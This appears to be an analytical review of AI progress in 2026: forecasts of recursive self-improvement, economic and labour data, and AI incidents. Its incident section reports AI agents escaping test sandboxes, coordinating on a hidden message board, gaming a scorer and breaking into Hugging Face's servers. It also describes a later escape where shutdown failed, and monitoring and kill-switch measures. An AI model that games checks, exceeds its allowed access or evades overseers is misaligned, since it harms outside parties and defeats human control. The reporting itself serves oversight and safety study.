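Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one. The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at running a business or treating patients, so progress could speed up sharply in programming, mathematics and algorithm design while most of the economy changed little. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

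Even within AI research, AI that helps with only some parts of the work may bring only a short spurt of growth. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI eliminated the computation needed for one, the total would fall by half. It couldn't fall further until somebody improved the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

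The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks narrow progress would soon become broad. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that methods developed for one purpose tend to work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images. He also says AI research has plenty of quick, automatic measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a measure that AI can't satisfy by cheating.

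History supports Patel on how widely good methods spread. But Wu's objection fits the controlled tests, where models did much worse when they had to devise their own measures of success. An AI that is excellent at raising a given score could speed up part of the research but leave people to decide what to score.

### The case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually very optimistic about technology, doubts that even fully automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing, and that impressive results in AI research often come with sharply diminishing returns.

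Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he draws on. Different assumptions about how much AI helps could explain most of the gap. If the true uplift over those 16 points was 1.6, Greenblatt's estimate from the spring, each point was worth about 3%, and the loop was about a fifth as strong as it needed to be. If the uplift was 1.4, the low end of METR's survey of technical workers, the loop was about a seventh as strong as it needed to be. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for someone who distrusts the claims of AI companies' staff.

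Naam also doubts that huge numbers of AI agents would make up for the weakness of the loop (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* supports this doubt by arguing that repetition and friction grow as a company adds more agents and computation. If ten thousand agents all try the same obvious idea, they learn little more than one would. This is a reason not to estimate total research output by simply multiplying the number of AI researchers by the amount each can do.

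But diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out an explosion. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but progress still accelerates because the supply of AI labour grows even faster. Evidence that each advance takes more research than the one before therefore fits both Naam's view and the opposite one.

Extending a curve fitted to past progress also can't show what happens when research labour grows with the quality of the AI, because people did nearly all the research in that period and labour grew as fast as companies could hire. Small errors in estimating r also matter a great deal near the threshold, since an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 would look almost the same in a few years of noisy data but lead to opposite outcomes.

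METR's assessment of Anthropic also weakens one of Naam's arguments. He wrote in September, six weeks before it came out, that there were no signs of acceleration. The assessment doesn't refute the rest of his case, and he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so.

### Faster progress without an explosion

Progress could become much faster without continuing to accelerate. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if no explosion follows, and he doesn't think society could handle that. At that speed, three years of progress at the old pace would take 12 to 18 months.

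The reason is that automation would greatly increase research labour all at once. Forethought expects that, soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Suppose r is only 0.5, but automation immediately quadruples research labour. In the earlier example, the first doubling would take 3 months instead of 12, and the next three would take 6, 12 and 24 months. Although each doubling takes longer than the last, quality would quadruple in the first nine months, compared with two years if every doubling took 12 months.

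The quality and number of chips won't stay fixed either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a second loop in which AI designs better chips. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money to buy more computation. These loops are slower because factories and power stations take years to build, but they could revive progress after the gains from software run out.

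### When forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved the most in the autumn of 2026. The group was behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every kind of mental work before 2028.

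The group's main reason was METR's report, from which it calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the model of Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The group then extended several trends to estimate when each would reach the level of a superhuman researcher. The trend in AI's research judgment would reach it between July and September 2027, the share of tasks automated at Anthropic in late 2027, and staff's own reports of uplift in mid-2028.

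Several methods give similar dates, but most rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, the figure the group uses for May 2026.

Their forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had previously forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026)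 reported little change. They deserve credit for publishing these revisions, but anyone planning around the latest date should expect it to move again.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks opinion has shifted in the right direction, but that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

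Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their disagreement on Patel's podcast in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives this more than a 50% chance and Erdil about 20%, though on the podcast Erdil said 10% to 20% over three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 and that faster research will then fix AI's other weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something. Erdil doubts that better AI could get so much more out of fixed amounts of computation and data for long enough to produce such a leap. His median date for full automation is 2040.

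They disagree mostly about r and the bottlenecks, and the evidence on both is weak, so neither position is unreasonable. They also agreed that their disagreement mattered little in practice, since a 20% chance of an explosion within three years is enough reason to prepare for one.

An earlier panel gave lower odds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study, published by METR in August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. They answered more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some of them might give higher odds now. But they would presumably have thought an explosion even less likely than a tripling, since full automation alone might bring about a tripling.

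## Surveys and economic data on how much has changed

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, and most people would notice it only when it affected their work, bills or safety. Outside those companies, the figures economists usually watch had changed little by the end of 2026. AI had spread quickly, but most people used it lightly, and neither total employment nor world output had clearly departed from its earlier trend. On the absorption test, progress has so far been gentle for most people, though some groups have done noticeably worse.

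### Wide but light use

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that 25% of US business establishments use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing, while adoption has grown more slowly of late among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that when the Census figure was about 20%, AI use at work was over 40% in a survey of households and over 80% in a survey of executives. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts, which matters because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and another has 110. If only the largest firm uses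 AI, 10% of firms use it, but 55% of employees work for a firm that does.

None of these figures measures how much people use AI. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on how quickly AI might transform the economy, cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In 2026, SIEPR still found that most firms with AI used it for only one or two functions or only occasionally. SIEPR also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said that AI investments had not yet improved productivity or changed their headcount.

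AI can be very useful for particular tasks without changing a company's results much. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff. But a 15% gain on tasks that take up a twentieth of the working week raises a worker's output by less than 1%, and a company can easily lose that much while it retrains staff and changes its procedures.

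### Jobs

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new US claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November 2026, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level in the series' history. Claims would be higher if AI were replacing workers in large numbers. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, compared with about 1.6 million total US layoffs a month. In Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

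Layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. They miss hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, and companies choose which reason to give. US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October, although AI was no less able to replace people then. Goldman used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June, roughly twice the average number of announced layoffs but still small.

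The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take on.

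Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it also risen by 10%, and this gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

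The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from about 18 percentage points to 9. Either something else was hurting graduates, or AI mainly affects graduates' work and the adjustment hides part of its effect. Interest rates are another possible cause. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after US rates began to rise in 2022 but before ChatGPT was released. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity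 to interest rates hardly changes it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such harm in unemployment figures. They used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when this group's unemployment is normally highest. The rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

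Both results could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, unemployment stays the same, but one fewer young person works in an exposed occupation. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. The household survey also has a much smaller sample, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that this limits what it can show about exposed occupations within a narrow age group. Fairlie and Wu's result makes a large rise in graduate unemployment unlikely, but graduates may still be settling for worse jobs.

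French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily has not differed significantly from that at other firms. European interest rates also rose in 2022, so these data don't establish the cause. AI probably caused some of the fall in hiring of young people, but nobody can yet say how much.

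### World output and AI revenue

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. No such acceleration has begun. The world economy grew by an average of 2.9% a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly less than the 3.2% average of the 2010s, according to World Bank figures cited by the political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes. At 2.9% a year, output grows by only about 12% in four years.

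So far, building AI has affected the economy more than using it. Goldman estimates that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. It also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

AI revenue is a more sensitive measure at this stage, because it can grow a hundredfold before it much affects world output. In 2023, Christiano guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion a year within another two or three years, if not sooner. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025, which is somewhat faster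 than Christiano's guess.

Christiano also explained how AI revenue bears on his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In a slow takeoff, AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while in a fast takeoff the explosion could come at far lower revenue. For the fast case, Christiano spread the probability of an explosion evenly over the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. On that assumption, someone who expected a fast takeoff would have given AI only a one in three chance of reaching $100 billion without an explosion, because four of the six powers of ten fall below that level. Someone who expected a slow takeoff would have been nearly certain of it, so reaching $100 billion without an explosion should shift the odds towards a slow takeoff by a factor of about three. Revenue may already be close to that level. If it was about $1 billion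 in 2023, as Christiano guessed, Todd's growth rates imply about $15 billion by the end of 2025 and about $120 billion a year later, if the pace of early 2026 lasted.

A critic in the same discussion objected that people who expect a sudden takeoff aren't committed to any forecast of what weaker AI will earn. For example, everyone already knew that software could do billions of dollars' worth of translation, so nobody should change their mind when it does. This is a good reason to treat the factor of three as an upper limit. Even $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output, so Yudkowsky's prediction of ordinary growth until the end hasn't failed either.

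The figures look less reassuring if powerful AI is close. From $100 billion a year, AI revenue would have to grow another hundredfold to reach $10 trillion, which would take about three years even at the pace of 2025. Growth may also slow. Todd points out that Anthropic, which has grown much faster than OpenAI, may not be able to keep taking market share now that it has caught up. If AI automated AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, and economic output began doubling every year soon afterwards, output would not have time to double over four years first. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's criterion, and because the economy has changed little so far, society would have had little chance to adjust.

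### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor predicted a large gap between what AI can do and what it changes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and deciding to adopt those products. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines their argument, describes a last stage in which organisations change their procedures, structures and rules to suit the technology. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. A company may adopt the editor in a week but take years to reorganise its teams around it.

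People and institutions limit the speed of the later stages. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to introduce the next one slowly. AI also has trouble learning much of what a firm knows, because it is not written down. Managers may also want to keep their staff, and one reason Hanania lists is to have someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

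Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to hold back invention, because developers learn from how people use their products. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed three hours of self-play to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop because they have to learn on real roads.

The 2026 data on adoption, productivity and jobs mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the later stages. Evidence from programming, where AI has gone furthest, does too. Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

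More output from individual scientists may not mean faster science either. A study cited by SIEPR found that scientists who adopt AI publish more papers, but that AI adoption reduces the total number of topics studied. Narayanan suggests this is because people who rely on the same or similar models end up with similar ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of invention has held up less well. Models have improved faster and faster at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers don't have to wait for customers. Four years of data also can't show that a change will take decades. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still prove unlike earlier ones. Narayanan partly accepts this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the normal-technology view holds unless a discontinuity occurs,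 such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Surveys of adoption can't show whether such a discontinuity will occur.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against harms that a few users can cause. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but an attacker needs only one capable model and one badly defended target. An AI company can automate its own research without having any customers.

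Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to misuse and accidents is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence. But resilience, like AI itself, takes time to adopt. Thousands of organisations have to find and fix their weaknesses, often with the same tight budgets and cautious procedures that stop AI from changing the rest of their work. The obstacles that give workers time to adjust can therefore also leave defenders behind attackers.

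### Public opinion and uneven costs

The backlash against AI in the US is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, which few people are in a position to judge. Someone might want AI to slow down because they fear for their job, distrust AI companies or dislike a nearby data centre. Discontent can still make AI harder to absorb, because voters who feel rushed may resist it regardless of how fast it is improving.

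The boom has also made computing power more expensive to rent. The price used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd, writing in spring 2026, found that it had risen by 30% in the previous four months. A university laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore run fewer experiments.

Progress has been gentlest for experienced people who already have jobs. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most AI-exposed groups of occupations has grown by about 10% since late 2022. Experience helps people less once they lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

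Many more people could join them in a recession. Goldman's economists point out that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. They estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, and expect the disruption to speed up in downturns. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but one month of losses does not amount to a recession, and Goldman does not predict one for 2027. In a recession, firms that have so far only hired fewer juniors may start replacing experienced staff as well. Those workers would have to adjust within a year or two, whereas earlier generations had about 20 years to get used to computers.

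## Incidents that tested whether AI could be kept in hand

Payroll and growth figures can show how society copes with AI that does what people ask, but not whether people can notice and stop AI that does something else. The best evidence on that comes from a handful of incidents in 2026. They did little harm, but OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own models had attacked another company, and its later fixes didn't prevent another escape.

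### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers test new models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model away from the internet and other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, in sandboxes. Hundreds of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models ran without many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products.

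OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, which wipes the messages; agents set up a new message board and get back online |
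| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in, then tells Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI had more than six weeks' warning before the break-in, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI also did not use its automatic monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests.

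Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the break-in, and staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they switched to a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI was still unaware of its part in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

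The known harm was limited. The agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained credentials for several of its services, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it hosts for the public. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on other services. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) adds that most of the agents' actions failed and they only simulated the most destructive ones. But by 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

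Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents behaved as they did, and METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours they had a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

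At least some of the agents probably realised they were doing something wrong, although early press accounts suggested they may not have. In the transcripts, some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, and others refused to take part. One stopped because of such doubts, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it took for permission. Impossible tasks seem to have made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

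Afterwards, OpenAI locked the research model away, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, whereas the real alert came eight days after it. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. Much of the failure was therefore ordinary, because OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped and had not applied them.

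### OpenAI's two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

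The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing. The company had also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". Fortune notes that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. So it is hard to say whether the company would have paused because of the attack alone.

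OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model under its new rules took about 20% as much computation as running it. When a monitor reported a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The rules failed in a real incident within five weeks. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task got online and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the rules gave staff to check an alarm.

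This agent's known actions were far less serious than the July attack. OpenAI published a report five days later and again stopped running its most capable models. The models stayed off for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI then removed all live internet access from frontier training. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out rules for each stage from research to public release. In September it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, though it admitted that a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration.

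The most direct response to the failed shutdown is a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the system breaks down. That excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If a monitor took 15 minutes to notice, as in September, and staff used their full 30 minutes to decide, the model would run for about 46 minutes, much less than the nearly three hours it ran before. In July, the system would probably have stopped the first agents before they had worked out how to cheat on every task, though it depends on a monitor noticing the problem.

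Not all other developers have reached the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its safeguards already prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

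### Claude Mythos Preview and the June withdrawal

In April 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as dangerously powerful, so an outside check was useful. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that broader capability indices showed a smaller jump. It was unclear whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. The difference matters to defenders because a model that is better at exploiting flaws shortens the time between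 someone learning of a flaw and having a working attack. This is worst for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and many organisations take longer than seven months to replace an old system.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare says the government now had one in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial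 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The withdrawal shows that a government can get a leading model taken out of use quickly while it runs on its developer's computers. It couldn't do the same with a model that people had already downloaded. It is much harder to tell whether these 19 days prevented any harm. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its system for testing models, so outsiders can't check what danger officials saw or what had changed by July. The withdrawal also took the models away from anyone using them for defence.

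A review before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release, and it did the damage while the company was testing it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said they had told the US government first. It did not name the affected algorithms or describe the methods.

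The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but also saw no immediate threat.

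The only visible damage so far is financial. According to a December Bloomingbit article, Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to meeting the warning test. Developers found the danger, governments heard about it before the public, and there is no sign that an attacker has used it. Withholding the methods gives organisations more time to respond, but it also leaves most of them unable to judge which of their systems are at risk. How much time they have is uncertain, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, others with similar models may find them too. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, have given themselves until the middle of 2027, and a hospital or a small bank will probably need longer. New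 encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored, so some of the damage could be impossible to undo.

### The November outages

Not all of the year's alarming events were AI incidents. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its disruption.

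AI still played a part in at least one of them. Organisations are hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has found, and a rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of work for the NSA's outage, which involved no attack on the agency and no misbehaviour by a model.

Organisations normally test a fix before they install it everywhere. If AI finds flaws faster than they can test the fixes, they have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and risking an outage by installing an untested fix. The November failures are weak evidence of how common this is, since the attribution covers only one of them. But they show how AI can cause disruption that wouldn't appear in a list of AI incidents. A frightened public may also blame AI for failures it had nothing to do with.

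### What incident reports leave out

The public knows about the July attack largely because Hugging Face noticed it. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have been the first sign of trouble, or the break-in might have gone unnoticed. Such incidents are more likely to be reported when the victim is good at detecting them and the developer is willing to publish.

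First accounts of incidents also tend to be too reassuring. In late July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts. Kahn reports that by late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the US and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. Soon afterwards, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating far more incidents.

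Companies were also searching much harder for incidents, so the rising count does not prove that models were behaving worse each month. The count alone is also not enough to work out how many incidents they missed. Fifty reports would mean about 100 incidents if monitors caught half of them, but 5,000 if they caught one in a hundred. The word "incident" can cover anything from a blocked request to a break-in, so tens of thousands of incidents may include very few that matter.

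Outside investigators can fill only some of the gaps. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It left out the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and whether the company's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to find the causes of an incident like this.

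A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report some incidents, including cases where a model hides its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the reporting duty applies only outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar attack.

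### Two readings of the same events

The hopeful reading is that small failures came first and people learned from them, which is roughly what gentle AI progress should look like. Hugging Face contained the attack within days. OpenAI accepted responsibility the day after it made the connection, let outsiders study the transcripts and gave up weeks of training. In July, an alert reached OpenAI's security staff eight days after the break-in. In September, the alert took 15 minutes. That is better evidence of improvement than OpenAI's tests on the July attack, because the September escape took a different form.

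Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the July attack did little damage, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, but he says that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, and that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

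His timetable is a guess. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow roughly three- to tenfold in 6 to 12 months. Most of the agents' attacks failed, and the agents often got in each other's way. Nobody has shown that growth on this scale would enable such agents to take over the internet, and defenders will have better AI too.

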